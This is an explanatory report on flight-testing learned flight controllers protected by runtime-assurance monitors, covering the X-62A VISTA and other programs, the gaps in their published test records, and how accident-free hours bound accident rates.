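# What Aerospace Flight-Test Records Can Show About Learned Flight Controllers Protected by Runtime Assurance

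## How a learned controller is flown under runtime assurance, and what a test record contains

Flight-control software turns commands from a pilot or autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces and engine. Engineers have traditionally written it as explicit rules, which colleagues can read and check against a specification. A learned controller is flight-control or decision software that gets its behavior from training. It is usually a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network over thousands or millions of simulated interactions to increase a numerical reward for desirable behavior. Such a network can fly well without containing any rules that a person could read. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) identifies the difficulty of producing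 enough verification evidence as a key challenge for using neural networks on full-size aircraft.

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted learned controller fly an aircraft while a trusted monitor watches it and overrides or replaces it before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. Engineers then concentrate their proof on the monitor and whatever takes over, which are usually far simpler than the learned controller. Several flight programs have flown real aircraft this way, and people often cite the flights as evidence that such systems are safe. How far the flights support that claim depends on how the protection works and what the testers recorded.

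### The loop of controller, monitor, switch and fallback

At each time step, the learned controller reads the aircraft's state, such as its speed, attitude and position, and proposes a command. The monitor checks the state, and where possible the proposed command, against limits. If both are acceptable, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If the aircraft is close to a limit, or the command would carry it across one, the switch sends a command from the fallback instead. The fallback may be a simple verified controller, a fixed recovery maneuver or a human pilot.

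A monitor that compared only the present state with the limits would often act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore has to calculate whether the fallback could still rescue the aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor of this kind and flew it on a modified F-16. If $h(x)\ge 0$ means that the state $x$ is within limits, their monitor computes

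$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state the aircraft would reach after a time $\theta$ if the fallback took over now, and $h_b\ge 0$ marks the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe from then on. In effect, the software simulates a handover now, finds the least safe moment between now and time $T$, and checks that the aircraft ends in one of these states. While $h_I$ is above zero, the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. The mathematical guarantee holds for the modeled aircraft, which in this case is a point mass flying in still air.

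Designs differ in what they do near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filters, which alter the command slightly, from switches, which fly a planned safety maneuver and then give control back. A latched design keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets a set criterion.

The choice affects anyone who wants to count trips, a trip being one event in which the monitor automatically takes control from the learned controller. With a switch the count is easy. But Guardrails, the system of Singletary and colleagues, blends the command $u_d$ from the pilot or controller with the fallback's command $u_b$:

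$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_d+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 well inside the limits and rises smoothly to 1 at the boundary, with $\beta$ setting how sharply it rises. Under this formula $\lambda$ never reaches 0, so a test team has to choose the value at which a trip begins. Two teams that chose different values would report different trip counts from identical flights.

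### One trip on the X-62A

The best-known example of this arrangement is the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It was built to imitate other aircraft, so it carries a second flight-control system. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes this experimental system as operating in parallel with the normal F-16 control laws, while a safety pilot stands ready to take over at any time. An upgrade in 2022 gave the aircraft enough computing power to run learned controllers on the experimental system. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the upgrade did not change the existing "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits.

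Suppose a learned controller tightens a turn in a practice dogfight, and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, starts to increase. An engineer watching the telemetry may notice first. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes* includes a standard radio call for warning the crew that a named parameter is approaching its limit. If the safety pilot then disengages the controller, the event is a pilot takeover.

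If nobody does, the system trips when the angle of attack reaches the monitor's threshold. The monitor also checks other quantities against their thresholds, such as load factor (the g-force on the aircraft), airspeed, sideslip, roll rate and the deflection of each control surface. When the system trips, it disengages the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The safety pilot then has "the original aircraft to fly safely," according to Chris Cotting of the school, quoted in Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*.

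The airplane takes a moment to recover after a trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. To leave room for this, experiments run inside a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's own. Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, gave the load limits with the experimental system engaged as +6.8 and −2.44 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe the difference between the two envelopes as buffer space in which the safety pilot can recover the airplane.

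With this protection in place, the experimental software does not need to be trustworthy. Thurling and Landers listed the computers that run it as not critical to safety of flight, and said that program changes could be ready to fly in under an hour. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the trip system with letting one team revise its learned controllers and fly them again within hours during the first AI flights in December 2022. This is very convenient for research, but it also means that the flights used many short-lived programs, each with little verification.

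The X-62A's fallback ends by handing control to a pilot aboard. An uncrewed aircraft has no such pilot, so its fallback must keep working automatically until the aircraft has landed or reached a condition it can hold. Thurling and Landers counted the pilot aboard as an advantage because VISTA could test software for uncrewed aircraft without a flight termination system, the equipment that ends an uncrewed flight before it endangers anyone. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes an intermediate arrangement used in flights of NASA's uncrewed E1 test vehicle, in which a pilot on the ground could intervene at any time by selecting a "safety mode" and flying by remote control. That fallback needs a working radio link and someone watching, which are easier to provide on a test range than in routine flying.

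Guardrails is closer to what an uncrewed aircraft needs. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn, and it returns control to the pilot once the pilot's commands are safe again. Singletary and colleagues flew it on the X-62A in September 2024, but on those flights it supervised a human pilot, not a learned controller. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, February 2026) still described the X-62A as flying with test pilots who can disengage the AI.

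### Test points, build-up and stopping rules

Flight testers divide a program into test points, each a planned maneuver or scenario with set starting conditions and stopping rules. *Test Point Flow*, a guide to running test points, separates the setup, the procedure that produces the data, and the recovery to normal operations, and puts a gate with entry and exit criteria between phases. Hobbs and colleagues show how this might work with a neural network in their analysis of a hypothetical formation-flying test on VISTA or a Learjet. The safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and between test points, and a second crew member turns the network on for each test point and off afterwards. The network therefore controls the aircraft for only part of each flight.

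Testers fly the points in order from easy to hard, a practice they call build-up. In the plan that Hobbs and colleagues analyzed, every scenario is simulated before flight, and early flights may use a computer-generated lead aircraft to remove the risk of a real collision. The plan's objectives start with collision avoidance and the geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross), first separately and then together, followed by the network's own performance. Singletary and colleagues likewise started with g-limits and went on to harder constraints, instructing the pilot to try to push through them. The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022) requires crews to fly from approved step-by-step cards and to get a new safety review before reordering the cards in a way that breaks the safety build-up.

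Build-up protects the crew. It also affects the evidence, because some of the flying takes place in conditions the team already expected the system to handle.

Stopping rules apply both during and between flights. Within a test point, the crew and the control room have agreed radio calls such as "terminate" and "knock-it-off". In Hobbs and colleagues' plan, the ground station, the lead aircraft and the test aircraft can each stop the test. *Test Plan Author's Guide* (Van Peteghem, Liebmann and colleagues, 2021), the handbook for test planners at Edwards, separates measurements needed for safety from those needed only for data. If a safety measurement fails in flight, the aircraft returns to base, whereas losing a data-only measurement may affect no more than a single test point. Between flights, the Test Center's policy requires a hold after any "unexpected test event", such as exceeding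 a safety limit, a hazard that occurs more often than predicted, or a planned precaution that fails. If the team suspends testing for safety, only the official who approved the test, or someone higher, can restart it.

Gray told The Air Current that every one of these flight tests had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16. The Test Center's policy defines a "low" risk test as one with little or no greater risk than normal operations *after all precautionary measures*. The policy took effect on November 23, 2022, about a week before the first AI flights, and the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) still lists it as current. For each hazard specific to the test, reviewers judge how bad a credible mishap would be and how probable it is, with every precaution in place. If the hazard could still kill someone or destroy the aircraft, a low rating requires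 a probability below one in a million over the period of the approval.

The "low risk" rating is a judgment rather than a measurement. The policy states that numerical probabilities are hard to compute with confidence for new and unproven systems, and it directs reviewers to use engineering judgment and past experience. Reviewers assign the rating before the flight, as a forecast. The rating covers the learned controller together with the safety pilot, the trips, the reduced envelope and the build-up, so it does not apply to the controller alone.

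### What a full record would hold

A complete record of such a program would have nine kinds of entry.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Hours | Time with the learned controller in command, kept apart from total flight time |
| Flights | Number of flights, and of test points completed, repeated and abandoned |
| Software versions | The exact controller, monitor and fallback on each flight, with the date of every change |
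| Conditions | Maneuver, altitude, speed, weather, traffic, and whether other aircraft were real or simulated |
| Demands | Every situation in which someone or something needed the monitor and fallback to prevent harm, including any they missed |
| Trips | The limit involved, the layer of protection that acted, and the course of the recovery |
| Pilot takeovers | The reason for each, and whether the monitor had already acted |
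| False trips | Every trip when no harm was coming, with the rule for judging so |
| Outcomes | Largest excursion past any limit, and any damage, injury or loss |

Instruments can log most of this directly, but not demands. A demand depends on what would have happened without the protection, which analysts must reconstruct from flight data or in simulation. This reconstruction is worthwhile because a count of trips alone mixes rescues with false trips (which aviation sources also call nuisance activations) and omits demands to which the monitor never responded. If a safety pilot takes over early, the test can't show what the monitor would have done. Some takeovers are unrelated to the controller. Under Hobbs and colleagues' plan, for example, the safety pilot takes control whenever a stray aircraft comes close.

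On the X-62A, it is especially hard to distinguish a demand from a false trip. The limits are well inside what an F-16 can survive, so a trip may occur while the aircraft is still some way from harm. An analyst could classify that as a false trip or as the safety margin working as intended, so the record needs to include the rule the analyst followed.

Protection may also be layered. Hobbs and colleagues place a collision-avoidance filter inside the VISTA safety trips, with the safety pilot as backup to both. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the Air Force has since evaluated added safety constraints to keep AI software within operator-defined limits. If an inner layer catches most problems, the outer one will seldom trip. A short list of outer trips would then suggest that the inner layer works well,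 but it would not test the outer one.

An entry can also look like a trip even though the fallback never took control. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 project called Have Raider, which flew an automatic formation-joining controller on VISTA. Its collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have started a recovery, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. Such a log is useful evidence about the monitor but not about the fallback.

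A test record should give measured values as well as whether each test succeeded. Singletary and colleagues report success on all their test points, and also that the measured load in the g-limit test exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. Both statements are fair, but a reader told only that the tests succeeded could not judge whether an overshoot of that size would matter elsewhere, such as near the ground.

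Flight hours are evidence about the software version that was flying at the time. A frozen version is a controller, monitor and fallback whose software stays unchanged while the team collects evidence. If the team revises the controller between flights, it must also show that the revisions made no difference to safety before adding up the hours.

Some of this information must already exist in official files, even if the public has not seen it, because the Test Center's policy requires teams to document unexpected test events and to report to the local safety office any other hazards that occur.

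### Four claims a record may have to support

People who cite flight-test records may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The test teams conducted their flights safely.
2. The fallback works when an aircraft needs it.
3. The whole system is safe enough for operational use.
4. A more capable controller would be safe under the same protection.

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the program had shown that such flying "can be executed safely and responsibly." This is a claim that past flights were conducted safely, and outcomes together with evidence of sound procedure can settle it. A safety pilot stepping in at the right moment is evidence for the claim.

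A flight can show whether the fallback works only if the fallback is needed or deliberately triggered, so even a long flight without such an event provides no evidence about it. According to the same announcement, test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is reassuring about the conduct of the tests, but it means that the dogfights did not test the human fallback. The statement covers only pilot takeovers, so it is still unclear whether the automatic system tripped.

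Operational use means routine flying for the aircraft's real purpose, without a test program's special protections. To support a claim about it, an analyst needs a frozen version of the system, and needs to know how often the monitor and fallback will be needed in operational conditions and how often they fail when needed. If the operational aircraft will have no safety pilot, the analyst must count every rescue by a safety pilot in the test record as a failure of the automatic system, unless the analyst can show that the system would have coped without the pilot. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the dogfighting program for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spoke in the announcement of having "to be able to trust these algorithms" to use them in the real world, but he did not say that the flights had met that requirement.

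No number of flight hours can directly establish a claim about a more capable controller, because that software has not flown. Defenders of such a claim usually argue that the monitor protects against any controller. The test-record entries that bear on this argument are those showing which limits were involved when the monitor tripped, and whether demands on the monitor became more frequent or changed in kind from one software version to the next.

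## Collect the record: what flight programs have and have not published

None of the well-known flight programs has published a record with all nine kinds of entry. The public evidence consists of press releases, trade-press reports and a few research papers, and an evaluator has to assemble it program by program. Some of the most frequently quoted figures overlap, and others have no clear unit.

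### Which flights belong in the record

A flight belongs in the record if a learned controller commanded a real aircraft during any part of it. A flight described as "AI" or "autonomous" may not qualify, because people also use both words for conventional software.

This rule excludes the Guardrails flights on the X-62A because a human was flying. The 14 test points that Singletary and colleagues completed are useful evidence about a monitor and a fallback, but they add no time under learned control. The rule also excludes Have Raider, the 2015 formation-joining project, because its controller was conventional automatic software.

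Adaptive controllers are harder to classify because they adjust themselves in flight, but usually by a formula that an engineer wrote. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, trace self-adjusting flight control to the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s. The X-15's system changed its gains (how strongly the controls respond to an error) by a fixed rule, so its behavior did not come from training. Excluding it removes some successes from the record, but also a fatal accident. An X-15 crashed in 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams, and the adaptive system contributed to the loss.

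NASA came closer to learned control with its Intelligent Flight Control System, which put neural networks aboard a modified F-15. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the test flights ran from 2006 into 2008, and the networks notably improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage. The project also raised concerns about unpredictable behavior in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a follow-on project to design more intuitive adaptive controls and validate them thoroughly. The F-15's networks corrected the output of a conventional controller rather than replacing it, so those flights are better treated as a precursor to the current programs than as part of the same record.

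Even in a flight that qualifies, training may have produced only part of the aircraft's behavior. Air-combat software may have to find a target, decide where to fly, move the control surfaces and decide when to shoot. If a network only decides where to fly, the flight has not tested it on the other tasks.

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019. In August 2020, one of the competing learned controllers, which the program calls agents, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the upgraded X-62A allowed the program to skip that phase and go straight to a full-size fighter, which saved a year or more.

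The first flights took place from December 1 to 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights, which ACE shared with the laboratory's own program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). AACO's agents fought a simulated adversary from beyond visual range, while ACE's agents practiced dogfighting against simulated opponents. The two programs sometimes flew within hours of each other, after engineers switched the aircraft's software in minutes.

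ACE included agents from four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DARPA reported that each flight contained many test points with varied starting conditions and simulated weapons. Hefron, the program manager, said that the team "didn't run into any major issues" but saw some differences from the simulations. Neither organization gave a count of trips or pilot takeovers, and some of either could have occurred without being considered "major issues."

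The often-repeated figure of 17 hours for these tests comes from a 2023 Lockheed Martin press release, *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*. The release first says that an AI agent flew the aircraft "for more than 17 hours", but later refers to a "17-plus hour flight" within a series of tests in December. A single flight of that length is hard to believe, because an F-16 would need repeated aerial refueling and the Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights. The test period lasted 16 days, so the figure isn't its length either.

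The 17 hours are most plausibly the total for all 12 flights. That averages about 85 minutes per flight, close to the length of an ordinary F-16 training flight from takeoff to landing. If a human flew the takeoffs, landings and transits, as the crews did in a later X-62A program, the agents were in command for less than 17 hours. Lockheed Martin's wording supports the full 17 hours under the agents' command, but its release doesn't break down the time. An evaluator should therefore record 17 hours as probable flight time and the time under learned control as unknown.

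An Edwards Air Force Base announcement in April 2024 gave ACE's total as 21 flights, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* dated them from December 2022 to September 2023. ACE's share of the December flights is presumably included in both this total and the earlier total of 12, so the two programs together made at least 21 flights and fewer than 33. The published accounts do not narrow the range.

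Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. The announcement does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. Either way, no unchanged version flew close to all 21 flights.

In September 2023 the agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The team built up from defensive maneuvers to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials announced the dogfights in April 2024, and some later accounts date them to that year, so an evaluator could count the same flights twice.

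Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that human operators locked onto the targets in these dogfights while the AI flew the plane. The two jets also exchanged data directly the entire time, which the Air Force disclosed only later, according to *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* from the defense news site TWZ. So the agents had to decide how to maneuver against their opponent, but they did not have to find it with a sensor of their own. As in the December tests, VISTA's conventional software could make the aircraft handle like a standard F-16.

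The agents had also learned some of the safety rules. DefenseScoop quotes a Defense Department update on how the team trained and tested them to stay within the flight envelope, avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules. This training affects how to interpret any trip counts obtained later, because an agent trained to respect a limit will reach the monitor's threshold less often.

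The only published statement about interventions is that pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. It does not cover the rest of the 21 flights, when the agents were newer and the team was still building up. The Department had not told DefenseScoop by publication whether the agents beat the human pilot, so the public record also lacks the result of the dogfights.

### The X-62A after the dogfights

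In the best-publicized flight after ACE's dogfights, the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet nearby (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight is good evidence that officials had confidence in the whole arrangement of agent, trips and safety pilot, but it adds only one flight to the table.

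*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a less visible effort. Within six months, a team trained a liquid time-constant network (a neural network whose internal response speed changes with its input) for live autonomous flight. ACE's training could take years. The paper also lists what VISTA still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The programs of 2025 and 2026 removed some of these limits.

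In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin ran Have Remy, a project to train agents that evade missiles. The fullest public account is in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations, randomized so that real conditions would fall within the range the agents had trained on. The best agents advanced through more realistic simulators, and at least five flew on the aircraft, in about half a dozen flights over Edwards that fall.

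On each flight the crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go" to start a run against a simulated missile. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded safety parameters. The crew then took over and either landed or set up another run.

The crew took control after every run, as planned, so a raw log of disengagements would mix routine handovers with real interventions. The endings that matter for safety are those in which the aircraft exceeded a parameter. Aerospace America lists this as one way a run could end but does not report how often it happened or whether the monitor or the crew acted first.

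First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled a maneuver that surprised the people aboard. To turn left, the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The aircraft swung through a wide outside turn that ended in a dive, and the negative g left the crew floating out of their seats. The maneuver may have been a sound way to escape a missile, but it shows that an agent trained in simulation can take a real aircraft into a part of the envelope its crew did not expect. The X-62A's limit is much tighter for negative load than for positive load. The account does not give the load or mention a trip.

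According to Wang and two other participants, the team wanted to find out whether the training method would carry over from simulation to flight, and all three agreed that it did. A count of missiles dodged would have meant little because some scenarios had no possible escape.

The Test Pilot School ran two programs, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, in parallel in April 2026. HAVE HEAT let an agent steer using live data from an infrared sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod. HAVE HOLIDAYS put several new technologies aboard, including an agent from another, unidentified company and a set of enhanced safety rules. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no number of flights, trips or takeovers for either program.

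The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), without naming the program. The details match HAVE HEAT, since the release describes the Legion Pod and a live target, a crewed T-38 jet trainer. Air & Space Forces Magazine also connects the total with HAVE HEAT, and Military & Aerospace Electronics states that the program produced all 27 intercepts over its eight flights. HAVE HOLIDAYS flew its own test missions. Captions to the U.S. Air Force's pictures for *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* date a HAVE HEAT mission to April 16, and another U.S. Air Force caption describes a photo of the crew after a HAVE HOLIDAYS mission on April 29. The 27 intercepts therefore belong to HAVE HEAT alone, and the number of HAVE HOLIDAYS flights is unknown.

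Lockheed Martin reports 27 intercepts but does not say how many the agents attempted, so the success rate cannot be calculated. It would be below 100% if any runs ended early because of a trip, a takeover or a lost target.

HAVE HEAT gave the learned system more to do, although accounts differ on how much more. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the plane's AI locked onto the targets itself. Lockheed Martin says the pod tracked the T-38 and passed its data to an agent, which then flew the fighter into position. If Lockheed Martin's description is right, learned software chose the flight path, but the tracking may have been conventional. The difference matters because a bad track and a bad maneuver need different protection. For HAVE HOLIDAYS, the official account does not specify whether the third-party agent was learned.

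### VENOM, the Gripen E and the uncrewed prototypes

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) attempts similar work with ordinary F-16s, six of which are being modified, according to TWZ. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent was flying a VENOM F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

The added equipment connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. VENOM's fallback is therefore a pilot in a standard F-16, and the jet's own built-in limits presumably still apply when the agent is flying. DARPA's announcement does not mention an automatic system like VISTA's safety trips. It also does not report any flights, hours, agents or takeovers, which is less than ACE disclosed after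 its first month. VENOM is still the program to follow, because several aircraft flying the same software could build up hours much faster than the X-62A can.

Europe's best-known example is the Gripen E, a Swedish fighter made by Saab. In June 2025, Saab and the German defense company Helsing announced that Helsing's learned agent, Centaur, had taken control of the aircraft on three flights between May 28 and June 3. Centaur maneuvered in combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The final flight used a real Gripen D as the opponent. A safety pilot was aboard each time. The Gripen E separates its flight-critical software from its mission software, so Centaur could choose the maneuvers while Saab's conventional control laws continued to fly the airframe.

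The milestone announcement covered three flights with one named agent, Centaur, but did not give the time under Centaur's control or a list of interventions.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in the second half of 2025. TWZ reported an operational test with both types at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) describes further flights alongside crewed jets.

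These aircraft would be the most informative entry if learned controllers were flying them, since they have no pilot aboard to take over if the software fails. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes them as semi-autonomous, meaning that they maneuver on their own but take direction from crewed fighters, which conventional software can do. Neither this description nor TWZ's account of the July test identifies a learned function, so an evaluator cannot yet count any CCA hours as learned control. An uneventful flight under a hand-written autopilot would not be evidence about learned control, and neither would a crash caused by an error in that autopilot or by an engine failure.

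### Two research programs that published more

The most detailed public record comes from a small research program at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology, which tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and August 2023. Konatala and colleagues published a table of all 21 trials, with the airspeed, altitude, outcome and a short comment for each.

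Their controller differs from the fighter agents in almost every respect. It is not a neural network, and nobody trained it before flight. It started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft and learned to fly one axis, pitch or roll, while the aircraft was in the air:

1. For the first 20 to 25 seconds the software moved a control surface in a set pattern, measured the aircraft's response and fitted a simple linear model to it.
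2. Using this model, the controller estimated the long-run cost of its current behavior, which combined errors in following a commanded pitch or roll rate with the control effort it used.
3. It adjusted its behavior to lower that cost, and then tried to follow a new series of commands.

In the early trials, these steps ran one after another, and the controller stopped learning before the final test. From the third trial of August 2023, they ran at the same time, so the controller kept learning throughout. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

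Five of the 21 trials failed. In two of them, the fitted model had the direction of the aircraft's response backwards, and in at least one of these the controller's commands were inverted too. In two others, the aircraft drifted away from level flight around the end of the first step. In the fifth, a model that predicted poorly produced an oscillating response. Four of the failures occurred among the eight trials of 2022, and none among the 11 trials with continuous learning. Continuous learning may have reduced failures, but the team was also gaining experience and refining its test signals, and the table is not enough to separate these causes.

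Even this record needs careful reading. The table marks the first trial as meeting the specifications, although the response oscillated, but describes the third trial as the "first success". The mark refers to the controller's performance rather than to safety, so a failed trial was not necessarily dangerous. The table does not show who ended a failed trial or how. The Citation keeps its ordinary mechanical link from the pilots' controls to the control surfaces, so the pilots had a fallback that did not depend on the experimental software.

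The published plots cover no more than 100 seconds per trial. If the other trials were no longer, all 21 together contain less than half an hour of learned control, excluding the opening seconds before the controller began flying. An evaluator can still learn more about how a learned controller fails from these trials than from the 17 hours on the X-62A, because the researchers listed the failures.

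The companion paper *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 design specifications and marks four as unchecked: learning in turbulence and wind, the detailed quality of the response, handling qualities, and adaptation after an engine failure. The last gap is striking because the research is meant to save aircraft after a failure. As an indirect check, the team changed how the aircraft flew by lowering the landing gear or extending the flaps before a trial. The controller followed its commands in every configuration, with some oscillation at full flap.

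Before any flight, the team used a search algorithm in simulation to look for the combination of modeling errors under which the controller performed worst, then retuned the controller against that case. The inverted models still turned up in flight, so, as with ACE, simulation had not replaced the flight record.

Google's Loon project provides the longest record, though from a much gentler vehicle. Loon's balloons carried internet equipment in the stratosphere and could not steer, so they moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. In *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network in simulation to keep a balloon close to a fixed point by choosing when to rise, descend or hold altitude.

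They then compared it with Loon's hand-designed controller over the Pacific Ocean for 39 days. The experiment used several balloons, and a single balloon in the air the whole time would fly for 936 hours. The learned controller kept its balloons near the target more of the time. Loon's parent company, Alphabet, announced in January 2021 that it was ending the project, so the record stopped there.

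The network chose only the altitude, and conventional equipment carried out the command. A simulator that Google later released includes a simple form of runtime assurance, in which conventional safety layers override choices that would endanger the balloon's envelope, altitude or power supply. However, the comparison studied performance, and its main results are time near the target and power use. Even a long record of good navigation does not show how often the network was overridden.

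Other programs focused their tests on the fallback, as Boeing and Collins Aerospace did with a learned system on a Cessna Caravan.

### The evidence table

A dash in the table means the accounts described above give no figure. The X-62A rows for 2022 and 2023 overlap, so their flights should not be added together.

| Program and dates | Flights | Time under learned control | Learned controllers | Task | Fallback | Trips | Pilot takeovers |
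|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, ACE and AACO, December 2022 | 12 | — (17+ hours is probably total flight time) | At least 4 for ACE, plus AACO's | Combat against simulated opponents | Safety trips and safety pilot | — | — |
| X-62A, ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | — | — | Dogfighting, finally against a crewed F-16 | Safety trips and safety pilot | — | None in the dogfights; otherwise — |
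| X-62A, Kendall flight, May 2024 | 1 | — | — | Pursuit of a crewed jet | Safety trips and safety pilot | — | — |
| X-62A, Have Remy, fall 2025 | About 6 | — | At least 5 | Evading simulated missiles | Safety trips and crew | — | Routine after each run; others — |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 8 | — | — | 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 | Safety trips and safety pilot | — | — |
| X-62A, HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | — | — | — (one third-party agent, type unstated) | Integrating new software and safety rules | Safety trips and safety pilot | — | — |
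| VENOM F-16s, from 2026 | — | — | — | First flights under AI control | Pilot with a switch | — | — |
| Gripen E, May to June 2025 | 3 | — | 1 (Centaur) | Combat beyond visual range | Safety pilot | — | — |
| CCA prototypes, 2025 to 2026 | — | — (learned functions not identified) | — | Flying with crewed fighters | — | — | — |
| Cessna Citation II, November 2022 and August 2023 | 21 trials on 4 flight days | Under half an hour (estimate) | 1 design, relearned in each trial | Following pitch- or roll-rate commands | Pilots | — | — (5 trials failed) |
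| Loon balloons, 2019 to 2020 | Several balloons | 39-day comparison | 1 | Staying near a fixed point | Conventional safety layers | — | — |

The columns for flights and tasks are mostly filled in, because an organization announcing a milestone has good reason to state how many flights it made and what the aircraft achieved. Most of the dashes are in the columns for time under learned control, trips and pilot takeovers, which an evaluator would need to work out how often the protection had to act. The trip column is empty even for the X-62A, although the Air Force could fly the agents only because of that aircraft's trip system.

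Instruments can directly log the numbers missing from the table, so most of them are missing because test teams have not published them. An evaluator can use these gaps to decide what to request from the teams first.

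## Calculate what accident-free hours can support

No public account of the X-62A's AI flights mentions an accident. To judge how strong this evidence is, an evaluator needs to know what an accident rate consists of and which rates the accident-free hours can rule out.

### The risk equation

For an aircraft under runtime assurance, the accident rate per flight hour is

$$A = d\,q + u + f$$

where

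- $d$ is the demand rate, the number of demands per hour
- $q$ is the chance that the monitor and fallback fail to prevent harm on a demand
- $u$ is the rate of accidents that the monitor does not cover
- $f$ is the rate of accidents caused by false trips.

Suppose a learned controller gets into trouble once every 10 hours, and the protection fails on one demand in 1,000. Those failures alone would cause one accident per 10,000 hours. A monitor that checks only g-load and angle of attack leaves a further risk in $u$, because the aircraft can fly into a hillside while both stay within limits. A false trip adds to $f$ if it starts an abrupt recovery maneuver when another aircraft is nearby.

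Total flight hours and the number of accidents can be used to estimate only the sum, $A$. None of the parts can be negative, so an upper limit on $A$ is also an upper limit on each part, but it doesn't show how the risk is divided among them. Flight hours help to estimate $d$ if the team also logged demands, but hours alone give almost no information about $q$, because a flight without a demand doesn't test the fallback. On a test aircraft, $q$ also reflects the safety pilot's help.

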